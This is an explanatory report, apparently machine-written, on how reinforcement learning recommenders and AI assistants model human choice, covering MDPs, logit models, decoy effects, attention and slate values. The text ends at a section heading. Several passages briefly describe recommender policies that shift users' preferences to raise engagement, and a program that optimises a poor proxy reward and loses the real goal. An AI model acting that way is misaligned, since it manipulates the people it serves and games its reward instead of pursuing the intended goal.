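# How reinforcement learning systems model the choices of the people who use them

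## What does it mean for a learning system to model its users' choices?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Its best-known successes are in games, but companies also use it to make decisions about people, such as which videos to put on a home page, which product to suggest at the checkout, and how much to offer for a small paid task. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (Li, 2022) lists several systems already in commercial use, including a Microsoft personalisation service, recommenders at Google, and a Facebook platform that helps decide which notifications to send.

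In each of these cases, the result of an action depends on what a person does next. A chess program can use the rules of chess to work out what a move does to the board. No such rules exist for a shopper, so whoever builds the system has to use a user model instead. A user model is an account, often only implicit, of how a person picks among the options on offer and how the person's situation changes afterwards. The part that gives the probability of each pick is the choice model.

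### One shopping session

*An MDP-Based Recommender System* (Shani, Heckerman and Brafman, 2005) describes an early commercial recommender of this kind, which the online bookshop Mitos ran, in enough detail to follow a single visit.

A shopper has put three books in the cart. Those three titles, in order, are the state, the system's summary of the situation. The system takes an action, which in the simplest version is recommending one more book. The shopper can take that book, pick a different one or pick nothing (the null option). A sale brings a reward, here the shop's net profit on the book. The new title then replaces the oldest one in the summary, with the remaining titles kept in order, and this gives the next state. If the shopper picks nothing, the state stays the same. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose a recommendation in each state, and learning means using past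 responses and rewards to improve that policy.

The same loop describes the three settings that matter here.

| Setting | What the system decides | Who responds, and how | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content recommendation | Which items to show, often several at once (a slate) | A viewer, listener or reader picks an item or leaves | Engagement, such as clicks or viewing time |
| Online retail | Which products to show and how to present them | A shopper buys or does not buy | Sales or profit |
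| Paid crowd work | Which tasks to offer and at what pay | A worker picks a task and decides how much effort to put into it | Useful completed work, less its cost |

The first two are similar. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, tell readers interested in shops to replace "creator" with "vendor" and "engagement" with "sales", and to leave the rest of the argument unchanged. Crowd work, in which people do small jobs online for a fee, such as labelling images, differs more. The person who responds receives money, and the platform cannot directly observe how carefully they did the job, which is part of their response.

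### Looking past the next click

The standard mathematical form of the loop is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that what happens next may depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, treat this restriction as a requirement on the state, which has to contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A state that records only the last three books a customer bought doesn't meet this requirement if the fourth-last purchase still matters.

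The long-term value of a state is the expected sum of rewards from then on, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so forth. For a fixed policy π it satisfies

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states. In words, a state is worth the reward expected now plus the discounted worth of wherever the shopper ends up.

Shani and colleagues give an example that needs only two steps. A shop can suggest a video camera, which the shopper will buy with probability 0.5, or a video recorder, with probability 0.6. Camera buyers tend to come back for accessories, and recorder buyers do not. They attach no prices, so suppose that the shop earns $40 on a recorder and $36 on a camera, that a camera buyer goes on to buy accessories with probability 0.8, and that the accessories earn $25. With γ = 0.9:

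- Recorder: 0.6 × 40 = $24
- Camera: 0.5 × (36 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 25) = $27

A system with γ = 0 counts only the immediate sale, so it compares $24 with $18 and suggests the recorder. With these numbers, the camera is the better suggestion once γ exceeds 0.6. The result also depends on how users are assumed to behave. If only 40% of camera buyers come back for accessories, the camera is worth $22.50, less than the recorder's $24, and the far-sighted system that suggests it is making a mistake.

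Platforms have similar reasons to plan ahead. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google researchers that included a live experiment on YouTube, notes that a recommender can give up some engagement now to probe a user's interests or improve satisfaction later. Boutilier and colleagues say that most recommenders in practical use did not do this as of 2023, and they think this significantly reduces users' long-term utility.

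It is harder to say how much planning helps. At Mitos, about half of the buyers received recommendations from the MDP and the other half from a model that only predicted the next purchase. Average profit per session was 28% higher in the MDP group, with a p-value of 0.08, so if the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about one time in twelve. The MDP also had an advantage besides planning, because its data recorded which books the site had recommended and the other model's data did not. When Shani and colleagues compared policies inside their own learned model, the optimal policy earned 118.5 shekels in discounted profit, about 1% more than the 117.0 earned by recommending the likeliest purchase. The live result is noisy and the simulated one can be no more reliable than the learned model, so the case for planning ahead rests more on the logic of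 the camera example than on these results.

Trial and error also has a drawback when the trials involve people, because a system must sometimes take actions that look inferior to learn what they do. A standard RL algorithm starts out acting at random, which no commercial site would accept. Mitos compromised by always making the first of three recommendations the current best and choosing the other two partly at random. The shop's owner refused to let the researchers randomly assign some shoppers to a site without recommendations, but agreed to switch the recommender off for a week. Profit per session that week was 17% lower than in the following week, though the season could partly explain the difference.

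Larger platforms run controlled live tests all the time. According to *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), detecting a small effect requires millions of users over several weeks, and those users may get worse service in the meantime. *SimGym* (2026) raises the same concern about shop redesigns that frustrate real customers. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) point out that even a well-run test cannot show what a given person would have experienced without the recommendation, and that withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial problems.

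The number of possible recommendations makes the difficulty worse. Mitos sold more than 15,000 titles, which allows over 560 billion lists of three books, and about 900 people a day put something in a cart. The system could try only a tiny fraction of these lists, so it had to predict how people would respond to the rest. Learning from stored logs avoids new experiments but does not remove this problem. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes evaluation on logged data as the dominant approach in research, even though it neglects the influence of recommendations on what users do later. A user model, which can be a formula or a full simulator, predicts the missing responses.

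### Where a model of the user enters

A user model can enter an MDP at three points, and the camera example contains all of them.

The figures 0.5 and 0.6 are response probabilities, the business of the choice model. Their influence goes further than it may seem. Ie and colleagues assume that a user picks one item i (possibly the null option) from a slate A, and that only the picked item matters afterwards. The expected reward is then

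R(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) R(s, i),

and the same weights P(i | s, A) determine the next state. An error in the choice model therefore distorts both the reward expected now and the future expected to follow it. At Mitos the starting probabilities came from purchases made before the site had any recommendations. Shani and colleagues assumed that recommending a book multiplies its chance of a sale by a factor above 1, that leaving it out multiplies the chance by a factor below 1, and that the other books on the list make no difference. They concede that the last assumption may be false. A moderately priced cookbook looks like a bargain beside several very expensive ones.

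The accessories represent a change in the user, because a shopper who buys a camera now has a use for a camera bag. The Mitos model allowed for such changes only through purchases, so a shopper who had just ignored ten suggestions was in the same state as one who had ignored none, provided their carts matched. YouTube's designers considered a richer state that included declared interests, earlier recommendations and the user's responses to them, but they too assumed that only the item consumed changed the user's state. They acknowledged that an unopened thumbnail might arouse curiosity. A user's state can also include the user's tastes. In the simulations of *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), some policies shifted people's preferences to ones they would not have developed on their own. Engagement was higher with these preferences, but people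 were not necessarily better off.

The dollar amounts are the reward, and in the example they measure only benefit to the shop. When a designer intends the reward to represent benefit to the user, it is also a claim about people. Ie and colleagues use the degree of engagement as the reward. *RecoMind* (2025), a more recent framework for large recommenders, combines several kinds of user feedback into one number. *MTRec* (2025) distinguishes feedback from a "mental reward", the user's own satisfaction with an item, which the system has to infer because logs don't record it. Sutton and Barto's chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, uses chess to show the danger of a reward that poorly represents the goal. A program rewarded for taking pieces may find ways to take them and still lose the game.

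Many RL systems have no explicit user model. They are usually called model-free, because they update their value estimates directly from experience without estimating how users move from state to state. They still make assumptions about users. A reward of 1 for a click and 0 for anything else treats a click the user regrets the same as one the user is glad of, and an item the user never noticed the same as one the user rejected. Shani and colleagues report that retail systems commonly assume that "people like what they buy". The designer's choice of state variables determines which differences between users can affect the policy, and the discount factor determines how far into the future consequences count. Assumptions are easier to check in an explicit model. An analyst can compare the 0.8 for accessories with sales records, whereas a click reward contains no figure for how often people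 regret their clicks.

### Choice, preference and welfare

This report distinguishes between choice, preference and welfare, which people often conflate in everyday speech. A choice is what a person does, a preference is what they want, and welfare is what is good for them. Systems record large numbers of choices but can only infer preferences and welfare.

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without any reference to states of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006), economists have largely not adopted this definition, and philosophers still dispute whether preferences are mental states that help to cause choices or only a description of patterns in them. Economists do still infer preferences from behaviour, and call these revealed preferences. Stated preferences are what people report when asked. *Solutions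 to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticises both, because people misreport what they want and react to the wording of questions, while their behaviour depends on which options they happened to have. Companies mostly rely on behaviour, which *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) attributes to the fact that stated preferences, such as ratings, predict behaviour less well. That is a good reason to use behaviour to forecast clicks, but a much weaker reason to use it to learn what users want.

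In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips to show that people's choices can differ from their preferences. The guest may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away, but the host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill it. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have welcomed a refill, and the host would have seen the same behaviour.

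What people prefer can also differ from what is good for them. Someone may want to drive across town to a highly rated restaurant, yet end up worse off than at the café on the corner because of the traffic. Uğurel and Yabe use this case to argue that a recommender should estimate enjoyment minus the burden of travel, and sometimes recommend nothing. People also want things for reasons that have little to do with their own good. A shopper who buys a novel as a present has a real preference for it, but the sale is poor evidence of the shopper's taste or well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from such cases that preference cannot be closely tied to both choice and welfare, because concern for others, ideas of justice and loyalty to traditions all influence choices.

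Accounts of welfare also differ. Some place it in material conditions, others in the satisfaction of a person's wishes (usually excluding misinformed ones), and others in a state of mind such as happiness. A platform that tries to measure how it benefits its users adopts one of these accounts, perhaps without noticing. A survey about how people felt after a session fits the state-of-mind account, and a check on whether they found what they were looking for fits the wish-satisfaction account.

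The distinction matters even when companies don't put revenue ahead of their users. Kleinberg and colleagues study a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. It can still leave them worse off because it treats longer sessions as evidence that they are enjoying themselves.

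## Which models of human choice are available?

To predict a choice, or to infer a preference from one, a designer needs a rule that links how much a person values each option to how likely the person is to pick it. Psychologists and economists have proposed many such rules. They differ mainly in what else can influence the choice: the other options, the order of the options, what the person expected, how closely they looked, and what they have learned.

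### Luce's rule and the conditional logit

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published the simplest rule in 1959. Each option j has a positive weight v(j), and a person who sees the set A picks j with probability

P(j | A) = v(j) / Σ v(k),

where the sum runs over all the options in A. If one option has twice the weight of another, people pick it twice as often.

The conditional logit is Luce's rule with v(j) = e^u(j), where u(j) is the option's utility, a number for how much the person values it. Utilities of 1, 0 and 0 give weights of 2.72, 1 and 1, which give probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Only the differences between utilities matter, so utilities of 11, 10 and 10 give the same probabilities. Designers usually calculate the utility from features of the user and the item, using a weighted sum or a neural network. Ie and colleagues say this family of models, the multinomial logit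 and its extensions, is probably the most common way to model user choice.

The exponential has a justification. Suppose that a person always picks the option with the highest total utility, u(j) + ε(j), where ε(j) stands for everything the designer cannot see. Models of this kind are random utility models. If the unseen parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance that j comes out on top is exactly the conditional logit. If they follow a normal distribution, the result is the probit model, which dates from 1927. With only two options, the conditional logit becomes

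P(1 over 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(1) − u(2))),

which is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual choice for learning from comparisons, including the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots.

Random utility has two readings. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) treats u as the part of utility that everybody shares and ε as the part that is private to each person. On that reading, a probability of 0.58 can mean that 58% of people would pick the option every time. On the other reading, it means that each person picks the option 58% of the time. We cannot tell which is true from one choice per person. This matters for personalisation because people have stable differences for a system to learn only in the first case.

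Many versions weight each option by e^(u/T), where the temperature T sets how random the choices are. For the same three utilities, T = 1/3 raises the best option's probability from 0.58 to 0.91, and T = 10 lowers it to 0.36, close to a random pick. Observing choices is not enough to distinguish the temperature from the scale of the utilities, because doubling both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

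Physicists call this formula the Boltzmann distribution, so RL researchers call a person who follows it Boltzmann-rational. Such a person makes mistakes, but mistakes that lose more reward are rarer. Game theorists call the same idea quantal response. In the quantal response equilibrium, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, each player is more likely to choose actions with higher expected payoffs, usually according to the logit formula. Those expected payoffs depend on the choice probabilities of the other players, who follow the same rule. This model is useful when people's choices affect one another, for example when workers compete for the same tasks.

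The formula also follows from a model in which thinking is costly. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, start with a person who has default tendencies q(a) and can depart from them only with effort. The person's choice probabilities p maximise

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/κ) D(p ‖ q),

where D measures how far p is from q, and a higher κ means more effort. The solution is p(a) ∝ q(a) e^(κU(a)). When the defaults favour no option, this is the conditional logit with κ in place of 1/T.

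None of these derivations specifies what the utility should measure. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) keeps the Boltzmann formula but applies it to regret, which is how far a sequence of actions falls short of the best decisions. Under this model, a person may prefer declining a lottery ticket to buying one that happens to win, because declining is the better decision.

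### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's rule has a strong consequence. If we divide the probability of i by the probability of j, the sum in the denominator cancels:

P(i | A) / P(j | A) = v(i) / v(j).

The ratio does not depend on what else is in A, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). A system can therefore estimate the weights from lists it has shown and apply them to lists it has never shown, which is much of the model's appeal for recommending slates.

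A standard example from transport economics shows how IIA fails. A commuter is equally likely to drive or to take the red bus, so each option has a weight of 1 and a probability of 1/2. The bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. The blue bus must also have a weight of 1, so the rule now gives each option a probability of 1/3. But a commuter who does not care about colour would still drive half the time and would take each bus a quarter of the time. Similarly, if a news clip and a cooking clip are equally attractive and a site adds five near-copies of the cooking clip, the model predicts that the news clip's share will fall from 1/2 to 1/7.

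The error comes from assuming that the unseen parts of utility are independent. But rain at the bus stop, for example, makes both the red bus and the blue bus less attractive. A probit model can include such correlations. A nested logit model groups similar options, so that they compete mainly with each other.

The mixed logit lets the weights differ between people. Suppose half of commuters give driving a weight of 99 and each bus a weight of 1, while the other half do the reverse. Driving has a share of 50% before the blue bus arrives and 49% afterwards, and each bus ends up with about 25%. Every individual still obeys IIA. Some failures of IIA in pooled data therefore come from ignoring differences between people, and modeling each person separately would remove them. However, the different groups can be hard to identify. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise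 choices cannot reveal how tastes vary in a population, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more options.

### Reading a list from the top

The models above treat the options as an unordered set, but people tend to read search results and playlists from the top. In the cascade model, a person looks at the first item and takes it with probability φ₁. Otherwise the person moves on to the second item, and so on to the end of the list. The probability of picking the item in position k is

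P(k) = (1 − φ₁)(1 − φ₂) … (1 − φₖ₋₁) φₖ,

and φ is higher for items with higher utility. If three equally good items each have φ = 0.4, the probabilities are 40%, 24% and 14%, and 22% of people pick nothing. The conditional logit would need different utilities to reproduce this pattern, and would wrongly conclude that the third item is worse than the first. The cascade model attributes the difference to position, and Ie and colleagues consider it especially effective for that purpose.

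The cascade model assumes that people take the first item that is good enough and never go back. It does not describe somebody who opens ten hotel pages, compares them and returns to the third. In the model, an item can reduce the chance that people choose the items below it, but it has no effect on those above it. An overpriced hotel at the bottom of the page therefore cannot make the others look like good value.

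### Gains, losses and small probabilities

Shoppers often do not know how good a product will turn out to be. The traditional way to model a choice under uncertainty is to multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, first published in 1979, changes this in three ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, losses count for more than gains of the same size (loss aversion), and people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. In the 1992 version, an outcome x has the value

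v(x) = x^α for gains and −λ(−x)^β for losses,

a probability p has the weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and a simple gamble is worth the sum of w(p)v(x) over its outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for a typical participant were α = β = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Personalized Risk Preferences for Recommendation*, use a pair of gambles to illustrate the theory. Most people would rather have a 1% chance of winning $500 than a sure $5, but would rather lose $5 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $500. The average amounts are equal in both cases. With the 1992 estimates:

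- 1% chance of winning $500: 0.0553 × 237.2 = 13.1, against 4.1 for the sure $5
- 1% chance of losing $500: −0.0397 × 2.25 × 237.2 = −21.2, against −9.3 for the sure loss

The theory predicts both choices correctly because it gives a 1% chance the weight of a 4% to 6% chance. Loss aversion is clearest in gambles that include both gains and losses. In a fair coin flip for $100, the possible win adds 24.2 to the gamble's value and the possible loss subtracts 58.8, so a typical person declines.

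To apply this to shopping, Ge and colleagues treat each purchase as a gamble over star ratings. The reference point is the rating the shopper expects. The gain or loss is the product's price multiplied by tanh(rating − expected rating), which levels off for large differences. For somebody who expects three stars from a $20 product, a five-star experience is a gain of about $19 and a one-star experience is a loss of the same size. The probabilities come from the product's past ratings. The resulting value replaces the utility in a conditional logit.

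In tests on six datasets of purchases and ratings, the model had to pick out the item each person had interacted with most recently from a list that also contained 100 items the person had never interacted with. On every dataset, it scored 4% to 9% higher than the best of four rival methods on a standard measure of how high the right item ranked within the top ten.

Whether prospect theory explains the improvement is less clear. The model learns five parameters for every pairing of a shopper with a product, so it can capture ordinary taste as well as attitudes to risk, and none of the four models it was compared with was the same model without the psychological distortions. Three of the datasets had no prices, so Ge and colleagues gave every item the same price, and the improvement on those datasets was about as large as on the Amazon data with real prices. The model also inherits IIA from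 the conditional logit, since each product's value does not depend on the other products in the list.

Prospect theory also does not specify the reference point, which could be the last price a person paid, the advertised price or the quality they expected. An analyst who is free to choose the reference point after the fact can explain almost any choice.

### Decoys and other context effects

In all the models so far, adding an option can never make people more likely to pick one of the others. In random utility models, this is because an option that is the best of three is also the better of any two that include it, so its share cannot rise when a third option is added. People do not always behave this way. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues give a hypothetical example in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, with two city trips that both include free coffee.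 At first, 70% of people choose Paris and 30% choose London. The travel agent then adds a London trip without the coffee, and the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. The new trip is a decoy, an option that hardly anybody wants but that makes a similar one look better.

Psychologists usually distinguish three such context effects:

- **Attraction:** a decoy that is worse than the target in every respect makes people more likely to choose the target.
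- **Compromise:** an option gains when it lies between two more extreme ones.
- **Similarity:** an option loses when a close substitute of about equal value joins the list, much as the red bus does.

Jennifer Trueblood found all three in an experiment about criminal suspects rather than products. Participants saw two kinds of evidence about three suspects and judged which was most likely to be guilty.

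Many researchers have regarded these effects as irrational. Chen, Chang and Howes (2020) argue in *Implications of Human Irrationality for Reinforcement Learning* that the effects can result from making good use of unreliable information. They trained an RL agent to play the part of the person. In each round it faced three gambles, each with a probability and a payoff, and could not observe their worth directly. It could calculate the expected value of one gamble, with some random error, or compare two gambles on one attribute, also with some error. Each calculation or comparison carried a small penalty. The agent then chose a gamble and received a reward of 10 if it was the best of the three and −10 if not.

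An agent that could both calculate and compare chose better gambles on average than agents that could do only one, at every level of noise tested. It also showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects with a single set of parameters. The attraction effect grew with more noise in the calculations and shrank with more noise in the comparisons.

The attraction case shows why. The target beats the decoy on both probability and payoff, while its competitor beats the decoy on only one of them. If the agent cannot calculate precisely, beating the decoy on both is evidence that the target is a good gamble, so the decoy is informative even though it is not worth choosing.

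This argument has two limits. Chen and colleagues adjusted the noise and cost settings until the agent matched the human pattern, and they do not claim a better fit than other models. The experiment therefore shows that sound reasoning can produce context effects, but not that it does so in people. The agent also learned from gambles that the researchers generated at random. When a seller adds a decoy on purpose, the fact that an option beats the decoy is no longer evidence of its quality, so a habit that works well in general can lead to a worse choice.

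Other researchers have proposed similar explanations. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), a work of economic theory, derives decoy effects from the assumption that people who face two options that are hard to compare rely on easier comparisons. In *Resource-rational decision making*, Bhui, Lai and Gershman review work that explains reference points and random choice as the best use of limited mental resources. If context effects come from stable preferences and noisy judgement, a system trying to learn what users want can in principle correct for the noise and recover those preferences, but if people construct their preferences on the spot, there may be no stable preferences to recover.

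De Peuter and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) assume stable preferences and turn the noisy-comparison theory into a model that can learn from data. The exact calculation is too slow, so they train neural networks to approximate it. They compare the model with the conditional logit and with a context-adjusted logit, which shifts the weight on each attribute according to the average attributes of the options on offer. They also test a combination of the context-adjusted and noisy-comparison models. The table gives each model's prediction error on four sets of human choices. Lower is better, and only figures in the same row are comparable.

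| What people chose | Conditional logit | Context-adjusted logit | Noisy comparisons | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three hotels | 573 | 553 | 536 | 536 |
| The more compact of two voting districts | 3,432 | 3,305 | 3,371 | 3,276 |
| One of six alternative-fuel cars | 7,414 | 7,290 | 7,322 | 7,345 |
| The best-value of three rental properties | 103,669 | 100,683 | 100,450 | 99,147 |

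The combined model beat the conditional logit by 4% to 6% on three of the datasets and by 1% on the car dataset, where the much simpler context-adjusted logit did best. The researchers who collected the hotel and property data designed the options to provoke context effects, so the gains in ordinary shopping could be smaller.

Another approach is to use a flexible model that learns whatever context effects the data contain. *Pacos* (2023) builds in three causes of reversals in online markets: shifting attribute weights, comparisons between items, and position on the page. *DeepHalo* (2026) uses a neural network that separates the influence of single options from that of pairs and larger groups, so an analyst can see which interactions matter. *Consideration Circuits* (2026) links several conditional logits. Its smallest version reproduces, almost exactly, a constructed example in which a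 decoy raises an item's share from 50% to 60%. That test provides little evidence about how people choose, because the model had six adjustable parameters and the example contains only three independent probabilities.

A model that reproduces a context effect may still have the wrong mechanism. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested 12 large language models on choices between cheaper and premium products. Like people, the models chose premium products more often when the purchase was for pleasure than when it was for practical use. But the purpose often changed their sensitivity to price and quality in a different way than it does for people.

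### Limited attention and effort

People also overlook things. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model by writing the log-odds of a choice between two options as

η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β is how much attention the person pays to that difference, and η is a default leaning, such as one towards a familiar brand. An even split between two options means that they are about equally good in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, but in Xing's model it can also mean that people didn't notice that one is much better. For example, two insurance policies might sell equally well because they are equally good, or because buyers missed an exclusion in the worse one.

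Uneven attention can even reverse a ranking. Suppose people who thought carefully would value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. In actual comparisons, 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C, because C's flaws are obvious only next to B. The majority is right every time, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B above A. The model gives each item a single score, and B's big win over C raises B's score more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

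More data of the same kind would not separate the three quantities, because choices reveal only the total η + βΔ, and many combinations give the same total. Even when a designer knows how attentive people are, the number of choices needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/β², so if people are half as attentive, the designer needs about four times as many choices.

Xing looked for signs of this in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. After Xing removed ties and pairs with few votes, 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots remained. If each chatbot had a single score, the margins between them would add up consistently, apart from chance. But 4.2% of the variation in the margins was inconsistent, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where each chatbot did have a single score (p = 0.008). Inattention could cause this inconsistency,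 but Xing notes that pooling different voters and questions could too. The inconsistency was also weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06).

A second dataset suggests that response times can add to the information that choices provide. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The most sensitive participant was six times as sensitive as the least. A single answer revealed almost nothing about how large the difference between the bars was, but response times varied with it, averaging 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles differs from judging products, so it is unclear how useful response times would be in a shop.

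Zhu and colleagues apply a similar idea to an AI assistant that proposes changes to a piece of work, such as an edit to a document or a computer program. The user accepts with probability

σ(κ[ΔV − ρ g(d)]),

where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x), ΔV is how much the change would improve the work, d is the size of the change, and ρ g(d) is the burden of checking it. Suppose that the improvement equals d, the burden is 0.5d² and κ is 1. The user then accepts a change of size 1 with probability 62%, size 2 with 50% and size 3 with 18%, even though the largest change would help most. A rejection may therefore mean only that the proposal was too much work to check. In this example, the assistant also learns most about ρ from proposals of about size 3, which the user will probably reject.

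In one simulated task, users had a preferred goal and found large changes hard to check. An assistant that planned two steps ahead, including what it would learn from each answer, reached the user's goal in 51.5% of runs. One that learned about the same user traits but planned only one step ahead reached it in 21.5%, and one that knew the traits from the start reached it in 99%. When changes were easier to check, the two-step planner had no advantage. The simulated users followed the assumed formula exactly, so the experiment tests planning with a correct user model but doesn't show whether real users behave this way.

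### People who are still learning

All of these models hold a person's view of each option fixed, but new users are often still finding out what they like. The simplest model of learning, standard in psychology, updates the expected value V of an option after each experience r:

V ← V + α(r − V).

The difference r − V is the prediction error, and α sets how fast the person learns. Suppose a listener expects nothing from a new podcast, enjoys each episode at a value of 1 and has α = 0.3. The expected value rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 over three episodes. If the alternative is a familiar podcast worth 0.5, the conditional logit gives the new one a 38% chance at the start and 54% after the third episode. Under a model with fixed utilities, this shift would look like a change in taste, but the listener has only learned how much they enjoy the podcast. A recommender also influences what people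 learn, because they cannot learn how much they would enjoy podcasts they never hear.

A single running average is too simple to explain much of human learning, because it has no memory of particular occasions and no role for the situation in which the person learned something. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) combines several established psychological principles into one model. The model stores prediction errors in layers of memories, and what it stores, recalls and forgets depends on context. Binz and Schulz fitted it to 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments. It predicted people's choices better than black-box models did, and in simulation it reproduced 75% of the behavioural effects reported in the original experiments. This is by far the broadest test of any model in this section, but the model may not fit shoppers as well, because they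 spend their own money and can leave whenever they like.

### How realistic does a model need to be?

Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that RL researchers rely too heavily on models in which people are rational apart from random noise. They discuss all kinds of human feedback to RL systems, including demonstrations and ratings as well as choices, and want models to be:

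- **Personal:** people differ in personality and knowledge. A novice may be unable to demonstrate a task well but still able to judge whether somebody else has done it well.
- **Contextual:** a doctor using an AI system at work may check its answers more carefully than somebody using a phone assistant.
- **Dynamic:** people's knowledge, energy and motivation change while they use a system.

Lindner and El-Assady's position paper poses research questions and reports no new experiments, but the evidence above supports much of it. Sensitivity varied sixfold between people in the angle task, and both decoys and learning change people's choices. Lindner and El-Assady also concede the main counterargument, that researchers use simple models to make learning tractable. More realistic models would probably make RL harder, and attempts to learn people's biases from data have had mixed results.

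The conditional logit can meet more of these demands than the paper's title suggests. Its utilities can differ between users, depend on the time of day and change after every interaction. But if each option's utility ignores the rest of the list, the model cannot represent how near-duplicates, decoys and comparisons between items affect choices. Among the models that address this limitation, the context-adjusted logit needs extra parameters, the noisy-comparison model needs neural networks to approximate it, and the attention model needs information that choices do not contain.

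Some researchers have instead tried to change people's behaviour to fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training and question formats that lead people to answer as the assumed model predicts. A company could use these methods with paid raters, but it would struggle to use them with shoppers.

It seems more promising to check where a simple model fails before replacing it. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out the exact conditions under which the Bradley–Terry model suits a set of comparisons. How much a failure matters depends on what the model is for. In the Chatbot Arena votes, the best set of single scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, which is negligible for forecasting the next vote. But an error like the one in Xing's three-item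 example would give the wrong answer about which option is better, however many votes came in.

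## How does a choice model help a system learn which lists to recommend?

A system that recommends one item at a time can learn a long-term value for each item. But most sites show a list of items, called a slate, and there are far too many possible slates to learn a value for each. *SlateFree* (Giovanidis, 2022) counts about 4 million slates of four items from a catalogue of only 100, ignoring order. *Generative Slate Recommendation with Reinforcement Learning* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 9.6 × 10²⁹ for ten ordered places and 1,000 items. YouTube had on the order of 100 million videos when Ie and colleagues ran their experiment there.

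If a system treats every slate as a separate action, it learns nothing from one slate about another that shares nine of its ten items. Even if it knew every slate's value, it would still have to find the best one while the page loads, often within tens of milliseconds.

SlateQ, an algorithm that Ie and colleagues published in 2019, uses a choice model to avoid these problems. It learns values for single items and calculates the value of any slate from those values.

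### From the value of a list to the values of its items

Let Q(s, A) be the long-term value of showing slate A to a user in state s and following the current policy afterwards:

Q(s, A) = R(s, A) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, A) V(s′).

SlateQ assumes that a user consumes exactly one item from each slate, possibly the null option (single choice), and that the reward and the next state depend only on that item (dependence on the selection).

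Single choice means that we can go through the items one by one, weighting what follows from each by the probability P(i | s, A) that the user picks it. Dependence on the selection means that what follows from item i is the same whichever slate it came from. Together they give

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) [ R(s, i) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, i) V(s′) ].

The slate A no longer appears inside the square brackets. The bracketed quantity is the long-term value of item i once the user has consumed it, which we can call Q̄(s, i). The result is

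Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) Q̄(s, i).

The value of a slate is therefore the average of its items' values, weighted by how likely the user is to choose each one. With 1,000 items, the system learns 1,000 values in each state, one for each item, instead of a value for each of 10³⁰ possible slates. The other items in a slate affect only the probability that the user chooses a given item, since an attractive item takes clicks away from its neighbours.

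Without a choice model, a designer needs stronger assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses another RL recommender at YouTube, which also learns about items one at a time. Its designers assumed that at most one item on a slate earns a reward and that an item's value does not depend on the others shown. These assumptions leave out the competition for clicks between items, which SlateQ includes.

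A drawback of SlateQ is that it needs the choice probabilities. Giovanidis objects that learning them from past behaviour means storing one number for every item in every slate, or almost 16 million per user for slates of four from 100 items. A choice model with no structure does need that many, but the conditional logit needs only one weight per item because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Many recommenders already predict clicks, and Ie and colleagues reuse those predictions.

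### Learning the item values

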